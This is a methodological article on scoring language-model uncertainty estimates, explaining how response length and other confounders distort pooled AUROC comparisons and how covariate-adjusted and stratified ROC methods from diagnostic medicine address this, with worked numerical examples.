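# Adjusting evaluations of language-model uncertainty estimates for response length and other confounders

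## How uncertainty estimates are scored, and where response length enters

Uncertainty quantification for language models estimates how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is true, so the wording of an answer gives little warning of an error. Uncertainty quantification methods give each answer an uncertainty score, and a higher score marks the answer as more likely to be wrong. Software built around the model can use the score to decide whether to withhold the answer, consult a source, ask the user to clarify the question or use more computation on it.

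Researchers can't observe a model's uncertainty directly, so they test uncertainty scores using the correctness of the model's answers as a proxy. They mark each answer right or wrong and check whether the wrong ones received higher scores. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, surveyed 159 papers and found that 146 tested scores against correctness; 81 of those reported only measures of how well a score ranks answers. The most common such measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which published comparisons use to rank methods.

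Response length can disturb that order. Long answers differ from short ones in the scores they receive, in how often they are graded incorrectly, and in how often they are actually wrong, so a method may rank high partly because it tracks length. Biostatisticians faced the same problem with diagnostic tests, where the level of a substance in the blood may rise with age as well as with disease, and developed ROC analyses that adjust for such variables.

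### The scores

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. The n tokens of an answer have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, each conditional on the question and the preceding tokens. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions.

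Negative sequence probability is −(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ). Many papers use the negative logarithm, −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ), which ranks answers the same way. Perplexity is exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n), which averages the negative log probabilities over the n tokens before undoing the logarithm. Mean token entropy uses the model's whole distribution at each step, not just the probability of the token that appeared. The entropy at one step is −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the vocabulary, and the score is the average over the n steps. The score is high when the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens.

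Semantic entropy is computed from several sampled answers to one question. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, so that "ten cents" and "$0.10" count as one meaning. Adding up the sequence probabilities inside each cluster c gives P(c), and the score is −Σ P(c) log P(c). Santilli and colleagues describe one version that uses raw sequence probabilities and another that first normalises them by length. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, weight each cluster's log-probability by its share of the samples. All these versions give one score for the question, not a score for each answer.

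To measure stated confidence, Goloburda and colleagues give the model the question and its earlier answer and ask for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the answer is correct. One minus that probability serves as an uncertainty score. A trained probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts whether an answer is wrong from the model's internal activations at the answer's last token. The probe learns from labelled examples, so it can also learn faults in the labels.

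### Why token probabilities carry length with them

Every pᵢ is at most 1, and in practice nearly always below it, so each further token shrinks the product. If every token has probability 0.9, the sequence probability is 0.9 for a one-token answer, 0.53 for six tokens, and 0.12 for twenty. A long answer can therefore get a higher uncertainty score than a short one even when each of its tokens is more probable. A two-token answer with probability 0.7 per token has a sequence probability of 0.49, while a twenty-token answer with 0.95 per token has 0.36.

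Dividing by length would remove the effect of length if tokens in long answers were, on average, as hard to predict as tokens in short ones, but there is little reason to expect that. Suppose the model gives a name probability 0.5. If the answer is the name alone, the perplexity is 2. If the answer also contains nine words of routine phrasing, each with probability 0.99, the perplexity drops to about 1.08. The model is just as unsure of the name, but the easy tokens lower the average. So a score that rose with length may fall with length after division. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, warn of this overcorrection, and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes even length-normalised likelihood as length-biased.

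Semantic entropy can also depend on response length when it is computed from sequence probabilities. Stated confidence and probe scores don't involve a sum over the answer's tokens, so length doesn't enter their calculation directly. They may still vary with length, and whether they do has to be measured.

### How answers get their labels

A correctness function is the rule or model that labels an answer right or wrong, normally by comparing it with a reference answer from the dataset. The oldest kind counts shared words. ROUGE-L, a measure from research on automatic summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the reference gives its recall, dividing by the length of the answer instead gives its precision, and the harmonic mean of the two is its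 F1 score. AUROC requires binary labels, so evaluators then choose a cut-off score to separate right answers from wrong ones.

If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", recall is 1, precision is 1/6, and F1 is 2/7, or about 0.29. Several published evaluations set the F1 cut-off at 0.5, which would count this correct answer as wrong. The answer "Paris" would score 1 and pass. Scoring by recall alone would pass both answers, since recall doesn't depend on answer length, but it would also pass a reply that listed Paris along with five other cities.

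Other correctness functions compare numerical representations of the answer and the reference, or use an LM judge, a language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer and decides whether the answer is correct. Goloburda and colleagues instruct their judge to grade the content of the final answer, disregard explanation and accept extra descriptive context. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists fourteen evaluation protocols, of which five used ROUGE variants and five used an LM judge, two of those alongside a word-overlap score. Experiments that swap one correctness function for another show that the choice affects the ranking of methods.

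### From scores and labels to the AUROC

Six invented answers are enough to build the curve by hand. In the table, the total is the negative log-probability of the whole answer, and the average is that total divided by the number of tokens. The average ranks answers in the same order as perplexity.

| Answer | Label | Tokens | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 12 | 3.6 | 0.30 |
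| B | wrong | 8 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| C | wrong | 3 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| D | right | 10 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| E | right | 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| F | right | 2 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

Given a threshold, we flag every answer whose score is at least that high. The true positive rate is the share of wrong answers flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of right answers flagged. For the total score, a threshold of 3.6 flags only A, which gives a true positive rate of 1/3 and a false positive rate of 0. Lowering it to 2.4 adds B and D, which raises the rates to 2/3 and 1/3. A threshold of 1.2 flags all three wrong answers and still only one right answer. At 0.8 the false positive rate rises to 2/3, and at 0.7 every answer is flagged. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, starting at (0, 0), where nothing is flagged. The area under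 the curve, with the points joined by straight lines, is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Their rule compares every diseased subject with every healthy one and awards 1 for the correct order, ½ for a tie and 0 for the wrong order. Three wrong and three right answers make nine pairs. On the total score, A scores higher than all three right answers, B ties with D and scores higher than the other two, and C scores lower than D but higher than the other two. That makes 3 + 2½ + 2 = 7½ points out of 9, which is again 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

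AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated, meaning that its values do not match the actual frequency of errors. Conversely, Liang and colleagues note that a constant score equal to the overall accuracy has no calibration error but cannot rank one answer above another.

The average score in the table puts 7 of the 9 pairs in the right order, or 0.78. The number of tokens, used alone as an uncertainty score, orders 6 of the 9 correctly, or 0.67, though it contains no information about what the model computed. Ielanskyi and colleagues include sequence length among the scores they compare for this reason. An ordinary benchmark computes a pooled AUROC over all answers, so most pairs contain answers to different questions. The two answers may differ in length, difficulty and subject as well as in correctness, and the AUROC does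 not show which of those differences put the scores in order.

Some papers prefer the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library for uncertainty scores, adopted from earlier work. To compute it, evaluators reject answers from the most uncertain downward and plot the average quality of the rest. The PRR is the area this curve gains over random rejection, divided by the area a perfect ordering would gain. A PRR of 1 matches the perfect ordering, and 0 matches chance. The measure works with graded quality scores, so it does not require a threshold between right and wrong answers.

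### The medical vocabulary

The statistical literature on adjustment developed around diagnostic tests, and nearly every term in it has a direct counterpart here. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, use the following terms for the quantities already defined.

| Diagnostic medicine | Language-model evaluation |
|---|---|
| marker, or test result | uncertainty score |
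| case (a person with the disease) | wrong answer |
| control (a person without it) | right answer |
| covariate, such as age or study centre | length, question difficulty, task |

A covariate is any measured property other than the score and the label. *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy* (Janes and Pepe, 2009) lists subject characteristics, the tester's expertise, the test procedure and specimen handling as examples. A covariate is a confounder when it is related to both the score and the label, and so makes the score look more or less accurate than it is. The paper's covariate-adjusted ROC curve (AROC) corrects for this by comparing cases with controls that have the same covariate value.

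The two fields can differ in which answers they treat as "positive". Some language-model papers, including Liang and colleagues' survey, treat correct answers as positive. Reversing both the labels and the direction of the score leaves the AUROC unchanged.

### Three routes from length to the AUROC

Response length may affect the uncertainty score, the errors in the correctness labels, or whether the answer is actually correct. Each effect needs to be handled differently, but a single AUROC combines them.

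Length affects the uncertainty score through the arithmetic of token probabilities. This can inflate a method's AUROC only when the correctness label also varies with length. If long answers are no more likely than short ones to be wrong, or to be labeled wrong, a score that rises with length will sometimes rank a long correct answer as more uncertain than a short wrong one, which tends to lower the AUROC.

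The label route creates such a link through marking mistakes. If a word-overlap rule rejects D, a correct answer ten tokens long, for its extra words, the six-answer example has four "wrong" answers and two right ones, hence eight pairs. The AUROC of the total score rises from 0.83 to 1.00, that of the average score falls from 0.78 to 0.63, and that of the bare token count rises from 0.67 to 0.88. The scores themselves have not changed, and the total score's wider lead is an artefact because it comes from predicting the marker's mistake. Santilli and colleagues use the term mutual bias for labelling errors that share a cause with the score. Such errors favour some methods over others. Errors that are independent of the score once the true label is fixed pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 but, provided the labels are reasonably accurate, leave the expected order intact.

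The truth route differs because long answers really are wrong more often, or less often, than short ones. If each step of a solution has an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, a forty-step solution is free of error about 45 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent for a ten-step solution. Harder problems also tend to need more steps. The direction of the relation depends on the task. Vashurin and colleagues point out that a longer summary may be better because it covers more of the essential content, while the length of a translation mostly follows the length of its source. Where length is related to error, a score that reflects length helps the user judge the risk of error. That does not settle how much credit the uncertainty method deserves, since counting tokens is trivial. *U-Space* (2026) notes that the length of reasoning traces, the intermediate working that a model writes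 before its answer, carries useful information about confidence, but that an uncertainty method may also exploit it as a shortcut.

Long answers may be labelled "wrong" more often because of labelling errors that depend on length (the label route) or because they really are wrong more often (the truth route). The two can look identical in data with only scores, labels and lengths, and a statistical adjustment for length will remove both the artefact and the real information. Separating them requires labels whose errors do not depend on length, for instance from careful human marking of at least a sample of the answers.

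## Mathematical results: how pooling answers can reverse a ranking

Once the labels are fixed, tracking length can raise or lower a score's AUROC only through pairs whose two answers differ in length. Sorting the pairs by whether both answers come from the same length group therefore shows how much of the pooled AUROC could come from length. It also explains how one score can beat another among both short answers and long answers, yet lose when an evaluator pools the two groups.

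### Same-group and cross-group pairs

Divide the answers into groups, such as short and long, or one group per task. Let W and R be the total numbers of wrong and right answers, and Wᵢ and Rᵢ the numbers in group i. The pooled AUROC compares W × R pairs. Of these, Wᵢ × Rⱼ consist of a wrong answer from group i and a right answer from group j. Write AUCᵢⱼ for the share of those pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score, ties counting half. Every pair belongs to exactly one combination of i and j, so

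pooled AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ (WᵢRⱼ / WR) × AUCᵢⱼ.

The terms with i = j are the ordinary AUROCs inside each group, which measure how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones in the same group. The cross-group terms are harder to interpret, because a wrong long answer may outrank a right short one either because it is wrong or because long answers get high scores whatever their label. A score that depended only on group, and was higher for long answers, would order every long-wrong, short-right pair correctly and every short-wrong, long-right pair incorrectly.

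Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove the formula by partitioning the pairs in this way. In their example of six items in two groups, the pooled AUROC is 0.89 although the AUROC in one group is 0.5. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of clinical prediction, points out that a pooled AUROC of exactly 1 guarantees an AUROC of 1 in each group. With any lower pooled value, the score may do no better than chance in one of the groups.

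Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, called the cross-group terms xAUC and used them to audit risk scores for fairness. In one example, they trained a logistic regression on data about COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with a higher score meaning a lower risk. Its AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, so within groups the score looks slightly more accurate for Black defendants. But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was paired with a white defendant who reoffended violently, the score ranked the Black defendant as safer in only 60 per cent of pairs. With the races exchanged, it ranked the white defendant as safer in 81 per cent of pairs. The within-group AUROCs do not reflect this gap because they never compare people from different groups.

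Questions can also serve as groups. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) expresses the pooled AUROC as λ times the within-question AUROC plus (1 − λ) times the between-question AUROC, where λ is the share of wrong-right pairs that come from the same question. A benchmark with one answer per question has λ = 0, so its AUROC compares only answers to different questions. A score that separates hard questions from easy ones may do well on such a benchmark without containing any information about the particular answer.

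Sampling more answers per question barely changes the pooled AUROC. With 1,000 questions and five right and five wrong answers to each, only 25,000 of the 25 million right-wrong pairs, or 0.1 per cent, come from the same question, so the evaluator has to compute the within-question AUROC separately. Any score that is constant within a question, including the versions of semantic entropy described earlier, gets exactly 0.5 on this measure because every pair is a tie.

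### An example with 200 answers

Suppose a model gives 100 short answers, 20 of them wrong, and 100 long answers, 80 of them wrong. An evaluator compares two uncertainty scores.

Score A has an AUROC of 0.75 in each length group. Its distribution doesn't depend on length among wrong answers or among right ones. A long wrong answer therefore outranks a short right one as often as it outranks a long right one, and the AUROC is 0.75 for all four combinations of wrong-answer length and right-answer length.

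Score B has an AUROC of 0.55 among short answers and 0.65 among long ones. It also places every long answer above every short one. For comparison, the last column below uses length as the score, with two values, short and long.

| Wrong answer | Right answer | Pairs | A | B | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | short | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| long | long | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
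| long | short | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| short | long | 20 × 20 = 400 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| all | all | 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.832 | 0.80 |

For B, the sum is 0.16 × 0.55 + 0.16 × 0.65 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.832. Score A is better by 0.20 among short answers and 0.10 among long ones, but a pooled leaderboard would put B ahead by 0.082.

B leads because of the 6,400 pairs in the third row. Long answers are wrong four times as often as short ones, so pairs with a long wrong answer and a short right one outnumber the opposite kind by sixteen to one. B ranks all long answers first, which orders every pair of the first kind correctly and every pair of the second kind incorrectly. A score based on length alone orders these pairs the same way and reaches 0.80. The information in B beyond length adds 0.032. Covariate adjustment, which the next section explains, leaves A at 0.75 and lowers B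 to 0.63.

### Simpson's reversal and noncollapsibility

The change of order between A and B is a Simpson's reversal. The best-known examples concern rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives an example in which treated patients recover more often than untreated patients overall, but less often among men and among women separately. The AUROC version compares two scores that rank the same answers.

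Two weaker effects are often also called Simpson's paradox. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) uses "Yule's association paradox" for an association that exists in the whole population but in none of its parts, and "amalgamation paradox" for one that is stronger, or weaker, in the whole than in every part. Length alone is an example of the first, with an AUROC of 0.50 in both groups and 0.80 pooled. Score B is an example of the second, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.65 in the groups and 0.832 pooled. Neither effect involves a change in the order of two scores. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a geographical example of Yule's association paradox. The density of points differs between two subregions but is uniform inside each, and a point's east-west coordinate has an AUROC of 0.73 over the whole map, compared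 with 0.47 and 0.50 in the two subregions.

A full reversal occurred in breast-cancer screening. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on mammograms from the United States and the United Kingdom. They then retrained it with cancers and non-cancers drawn equally from both sources, so that identifying an image's source would help less.

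| Network | US exams | UK exams | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| retrained | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |

The retrained network was better in each country but worse on the pooled exams. The UK test set had 590 cancers in 1,880 exams, while the US set had 102 in 11,593. About 77 per cent of all cancer/non-cancer pairs therefore compare a UK cancer with a US exam without cancer, and a network that gives UK images higher scores gets most of those pairs right. The pair formula implies that the cross-country pairs had an average value of about 0.97 for the original network and 0.93 for the retrained one. The retrained network's advantage is less certain in the US than in the UK. With only 102 US cancers, the 95 per cent interval for the original network's US figure runs from 0.792 to 0.878, which includes the retrained network's 0.861.

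Noncollapsibility is the more general property behind these cases. A measure is collapsible if its value for all the data is a weighted average of its values in the groups. AUROC isn't, because it includes cross-group pairs. Sudjianto and Liu contrast it with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. The Brier score is an average over single answers, so its overall value is the average of the group values weighted by group size. Two methods tested on the same answers have the same weights, so a Simpson's reversal is impossible because a method with a better Brier score in every group also has a better one overall.

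Pooling can also change a single score's AUROC without reversing any ranking, even when the grouping variable is unrelated to error. If the example is changed so that half the short answers and half the long answers are wrong, with A and B as before, each combination has 2,500 pairs. B's pooled AUROC is then (0.55 + 0.65 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.55, although its average over the two groups is 0.60. Length is no longer a confounder, because it is unrelated to the label, but it still adds variation to B's scores that has no bearing on correctness, and this lowers B's pooled AUROC. A's AUROC is still 0.75, so A still ranks first. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) cites *Collapsibility of performance metrics in clinical predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) on noncollapsibility and on the split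 into within-group and cross-group pairs.

A model from Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, can be used to distinguish confounding from noncollapsibility when the covariate is continuous. At covariate value x, test results are normally distributed with mean 0.5 + x in controls and 0.75 + x in cases, and a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. The AUROC is therefore 0.72 at every x. They vary only the distribution of x, keeping its standard deviation at 0.15. If x averages 0 in both groups, the pooled AUROC is 0.70. If x averages 0.4 in cases and 0 in controls, it is 0.91. If x averages 0 in cases and 0.4 in controls, it is 0.38, which is worse than chance. The small drop from 0.72 to 0.70 is due to noncollapsibility without confounding. The two large changes come mainly from confounding, and they show that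 confounding can make a test look either more or less accurate than it is.

### What happens when the mix of groups changes

Half of the 200 answers were short and half were long, but another benchmark or set of users will have a different mix. Suppose the error rate in each length group stays the same, and both scores behave as before within and across the groups.

| Share of short answers | A | B | Length alone |
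|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.640 |
| 30% | 0.750 | 0.820 | 0.767 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.832 | 0.800 |
| 70% | 0.750 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| 90% | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.640 |

B wins in the middle of the range and A wins at both ends, where most answers have one length and there are fewer cross-group pairs. AUROC can change when the number of errors changes because the groups have changed size, even though people often describe it as independent of how common errors are. That description holds when an evaluator adds or removes wrong answers at random.

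Movahhedrad and colleagues give the general formula. Let qᵢ be group i's share of the answers, eᵢ its error rate, and p = Σᵢ qᵢeᵢ the overall error rate. A fraction qᵢeᵢ/p of the wrong answers comes from group i, and a fraction qⱼ(1 − eⱼ)/(1 − p) of the right answers from group j. If dᵢⱼ is A's AUCᵢⱼ minus B's, then

A's pooled AUROC − B's = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢqⱼ eᵢ(1 − eⱼ) dᵢⱼ / (p(1 − p)).

The numerator and denominator are both quadratic forms in the shares, meaning sums of terms that each multiply two shares. The denominator is always positive, so the numerator alone determines which score ranks higher.

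For two groups with shares s and t, the numerator is as² + 2bst + ct². Here a and c come from the same-group comparisons, and 2b is the sum of the two cross-group terms. A is at least as good as B at every mix exactly when a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and b + √(ac) ≥ 0. The first two conditions say that A doesn't lose inside either group. The third follows from rewriting the numerator, when a and c are not negative, as

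(√a·s − √c·t)² + 2(b + √(ac))·st.

If a and c are positive and b + √(ac) is negative, the evaluator can choose shares that make the square zero, leaving only a negative term. A large enough deficit in the cross-group pairs can therefore outweigh a win in each group.

In the 200-answer example, a = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.032 and c = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.016. The cross-group part is 2b = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.8 × (−0.25) = −0.13. Then b + √(ac) is −0.065 + 0.023, or about −0.042, so the third condition fails. Setting the numerator to zero shows that B has the higher pooled AUROC whenever between 11 and 80 per cent of the answers are short.

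Checking every pair of groups in this way is not enough when there are three or more. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove this with an extreme construction that uses two scores. The first score has a separate range of values for each task, so every answer in task 2 scores above every answer in task 1, and every answer in task 3 scores above all of those. Within each task, it ranks every wrong answer above every right one. The second score gives 0 to every right answer. It gives 1 to a wrong answer with probability 17/24 and −1 otherwise, so its AUROC is 17/24, about 0.71, within every task and for every mix of tasks.

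The first score has the higher AUROC on any single task, at 1. With two tasks in equal shares, half of the pairs come from the same task and are all in the right order. The other half are in the right order only when the wrong answer belongs to the higher-numbered task, which happens half the time. The AUROC is therefore ½ + ¼ = 0.75, still above 0.71, and unequal shares would raise it further. With three tasks in equal shares, only a third of the pairs come from the same task, and the ranking reverses because the AUROC falls to ⅓ + ⅓ = 0.67.

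For any number of groups K and any smaller number m, the same construction gives a case where one score ranks above another on every mix of up to m groups but below it on the equal mix of all K. In the saved language-model scores that Movahhedrad and colleagues re-analysed, every reversal appeared in some mix of two tasks, so their data did not contain the worst case this theorem describes.

They also prove that deciding whether one score is at least as good as another at every mix is coNP-hard, so no efficient method works for all inputs unless P = NP. They prove this by constructing, for any symmetric matrix of rational numbers between −1 and 1, two scores whose AUROC gap is a positive constant times the matrix's quadratic form. The problem remains coNP-hard even when exactly half the answers in each group are wrong. An exact calculation is still feasible for a handful of groups, and they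 run one for up to four.

For more groups, an evaluator can try every mix whose shares are multiples of 1/m. Positive gaps on this grid don't guarantee positive gaps at the mixes between its points, so the evaluator needs to apply a correction. If γ is the smallest gap on the grid and β is the largest gap inside any single group, the smallest gap across all mixes is at least (mγ − β)/(m − 1). With m = 40 and β = 0.20, a smallest grid gap of 0.02 guarantees a gap of at least 0.015 at every mix. A smallest grid gap of 0.001 gives a bound of −0.004, which doesn't rule out a negative gap at some mix.

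A score that wins in every group also wins on the pooled answers if each score's overall distribution, counting right and wrong answers together, is the same in every group. The numerator then reduces to a sum of within-group gaps with positive weights. An evaluator can meet this condition by replacing each score with its rank inside the group, but this discards whatever the group itself indicates about the risk of error. If long answers are wrong more often, the transformed score can no longer reflect that.

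All these results assume that both scores rate the same answers and that only the groups' shares change. The formula doesn't apply when the two scores belong to different models, because the labels then change too. It also doesn't cover changes within a group, such as long answers becoming more accurate.

A simpler version of the problem arises when the groups differ only in the kind of error. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies verifiers, models that check one requirement of a task, while a second model trains to meet all the requirements. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one verifier checked whether the solution put its final answer in a box, as instructed. The share of failed solutions that had the box and failed for another reason rose from 16 per cent before training to 96 per cent after. The verifier's AUROC for overall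 success fell from 0.92 to 0.51, though its AUROC for telling successes from solutions without the box barely changed, from 0.997 to 0.995. The verifier could still recognise solutions without the box, but these had become a small share of the failures.

The change can also reverse a ranking. Here the pooled AUROC is (1 − r) times the AUROC on the kind of failure the verifier checks for plus r times the AUROC on other failures, where r is the others' share of all failures. In a second task, Cieślak and Łubiński compared a trained verifier with an exact check of the same requirement. The trained verifier had an AUROC of 0.966 on the failures it checks for and 0.519 on the rest, against 1 and 0.5 for the exact check. The two pooled AUROCs are therefore equal when r = 0.034/(0.034 + 0.019), or 0.64, and the trained verifier's is higher when r is larger. The observed share was 0.97, so the trained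 verifier ranked above the exact check, 0.532 to 0.515. The same calculation applies to an uncertainty score that detects some kinds of error better than others, since a newer model may make a different mixture of mistakes.

### The user with a single threshold

The pooled AUROC is still calculated correctly. Each point on the pooled ROC curve shows the result of applying one threshold to every answer, whatever its length. A user who does this has to decide whether a long answer deserves more suspicion than a short one, so the cross-group pairs belong in the measure. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez contrast this with the covariate-adjusted curve, which describes a user who sets a separate threshold at each covariate value so that the false positive rate is the same at all of them. Movahhedrad and colleagues likewise recommend the pooled AUROC when one score has to rank answers across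 tasks, and an average of within-task AUROCs when answers are ranked only within each task.

Suppose a user has time to check 100 of the 200 answers. The 100 answers with the highest B scores are the long ones, and 80 of them are wrong. The 100 with the highest A scores include about 68 wrong answers, if A is normally distributed with the same spread among wrong and right answers. B is therefore the better choice for this user and this mix of answers, but only if the labels are free of the length-dependent marking errors described earlier.

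The pooled AUROC gives credit for length by design. Cieślak and Łubiński note that the score with the highest possible pooled AUROC ranks answers by their probability of being wrong given everything known about them, including their length. But checking the 100 long answers for their length alone also finds 80 errors.

A more useful question for that user is which score adds more information beyond length. Ranking the long answers first and using A to order the answers within each group gives a pooled AUROC of 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.64 = 0.88. Doing the same with B leaves its pooled AUROC at 0.832, because B already ranks the long answers first. When both scores are combined with length, A also has the higher pooled AUROC.

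## Statistical methods: covariate-adjusted and stratified ROC curves

Biostatisticians use a covariate in three ways, and Janes and colleagues give a separate method for each. They can adjust for the covariate by comparing cases only with controls that share its value. They can model how the marker's accuracy varies with the covariate. Or they can treat the covariate as a predictor and measure how much accuracy the marker adds. In the example with 200 answers, where long answers are wrong more often, the three methods give these results.

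| Question | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the score among answers of similar length? | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| How does its accuracy vary with length? | 0.75 short, 0.75 long | 0.55 short, 0.65 long |
| How much does it add to length, which alone reaches 0.80? | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz (2020), in *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*, recommend adjustment when the covariate shifts test results without changing how well the test separates cases from controls. When the separation itself changes, they recommend reporting accuracy at each covariate value. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, add that when a covariate predicts the disease, combining it with the marker may be better than adjusting for it. Response length can raise all three issues at once.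 It affects scores computed from token probabilities, a score may work better on short answers than on long ones, and long answers may actually be wrong more often.

To measure what a marker adds, Janes and colleagues fit two logistic regressions, one that predicts disease from the covariate alone and one that also uses the marker, and compare the ROC curves of their predictions. A regression looks too accurate on the data used to fit it, so they suggest cross-validation, which tests the regression on data left out of the fit.

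A high AUROC for the marker and covariate combined doesn't show that the marker is good. Janes and Pepe give two examples in which both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the first, cases average 0.5 higher than controls on the marker and 1.5 higher on the covariate, and the correlation between the two is 0.1. In the second, cases average 1.5 higher on both, and the correlation is 0.9. These assumptions imply the following AUROCs.

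| Example | Marker alone | Covariate alone | Both combined | Marker, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak marker, correlation 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| strong marker, correlation 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

An uncertainty score like the second marker would do well on a pooled leaderboard, but among answers of the same length it would be no better than the first marker. The adjusted AUROC can also be high even when the score adds little to what length already predicts. If length alone reached an AUROC of 0.99, a score with an adjusted AUROC of 0.75 could add at most 0.01.

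### A simulated example with two study centres

Janes and colleagues illustrate the need for adjustment with simulated data from two study centres. Controls tend to have higher marker values in centre 1 than in centre 0, but the marker separates cases from controls equally well in both, so the centres share the same ROC curve. The pooled ROC curve lies above this shared curve when 36 per cent of subjects in centre 0 and 83 per cent in centre 1 are cases, and below it when 50 per cent are cases in both.

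In the first version, cases are much more common in the centre with the higher readings, so part of the marker's apparent accuracy in the pooled curve comes from helping to identify the centre. In the second, knowing the centre doesn't help to predict disease, but the difference in readings still distorts comparisons between a case in one centre and a control in the other. The same effect, noncollapsibility, put score B's pooled AUROC below its average over the two length groups when long and short answers were wrong equally often.

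### The adjusted curve and placement values

Let x be a covariate value, such as a length of 40 tokens. For each x, choose the threshold c(x, t) that flags a share t of the right answers with that value. The covariate-specific ROC curve is the share of wrong answers with the same value that this threshold flags:

ROCₓ(t) = P(score ≥ c(x, t) | the answer is wrong and its covariate value is x).

The covariate-adjusted curve averages these curves over the wrong answers:

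AROC(t) = Σₓ wₓ ROCₓ(t),

where wₓ is the share of all wrong answers that have the value x. For a continuous covariate, an integral replaces the sum.

Placement values also give this curve. The placement value U of a wrong answer is the share of right answers with the same covariate value whose scores are at least as high. If a wrong 40-token answer has a placement value of 0.03, then 3 per cent of right 40-token answers score at least as high. A threshold that flags 5 per cent of those right answers also flags the wrong one, but a threshold that flags 2 per cent doesn't.

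The same reasoning works at every length. Leaving ties aside, the threshold c(x, t) flags a wrong answer exactly when U ≤ t. The share of all wrong answers flagged is therefore P(U ≤ t), and

AROC(t) = P(U ≤ t).

The AROC is the cumulative distribution of the placement values. Its value at t is also the detection rate for a user who sets a separate threshold for each length, so that the false positive rate at that length is t. The overall false positive rate is then also t.

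The area under the AROC is 1 minus the average placement value. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn wrong answer scores higher than a randomly drawn right answer with the same covariate value. Janes and colleagues think this area has little clinical relevance, because doctors never have to decide which of two people is ill. They prefer the detection rate at a chosen false positive rate. A user of uncertainty scores might want to know what share of wrong answers a score flags when it also flags 5 per cent of right answers at every length.

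The AROC depends only on the order of scores among answers with the same covariate value. Dividing every score by 40 doesn't change the order among answers with exactly 40 tokens, so the total negative log-probability of an answer and its average per token have identical AROCs when the covariate is the exact token count. The same is true of any correction that, at each length, only shifts the scores or multiplies them by a positive number. Full adjustment for length therefore can't show whether such a correction improved a score, although the pooled AUROC may change a great deal.

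The pooled curve uses one threshold for all answers, which usually gives different false positive rates at different lengths. If length is unrelated to error and the score has the same concave ROC curve at every length, these differences can lower the detection rate but never raise it. Suppose half the answers are long, and a single threshold flags 2 per cent of the correct short answers and 18 per cent of the correct long ones. Separate thresholds could flag 10 per cent of each, for the same overall false positive rate. They would catch at least as many errors, because a concave curve gets less steep as the false positive rate rises, so the gain in detection on short answers is at least as large as the loss on long ones.

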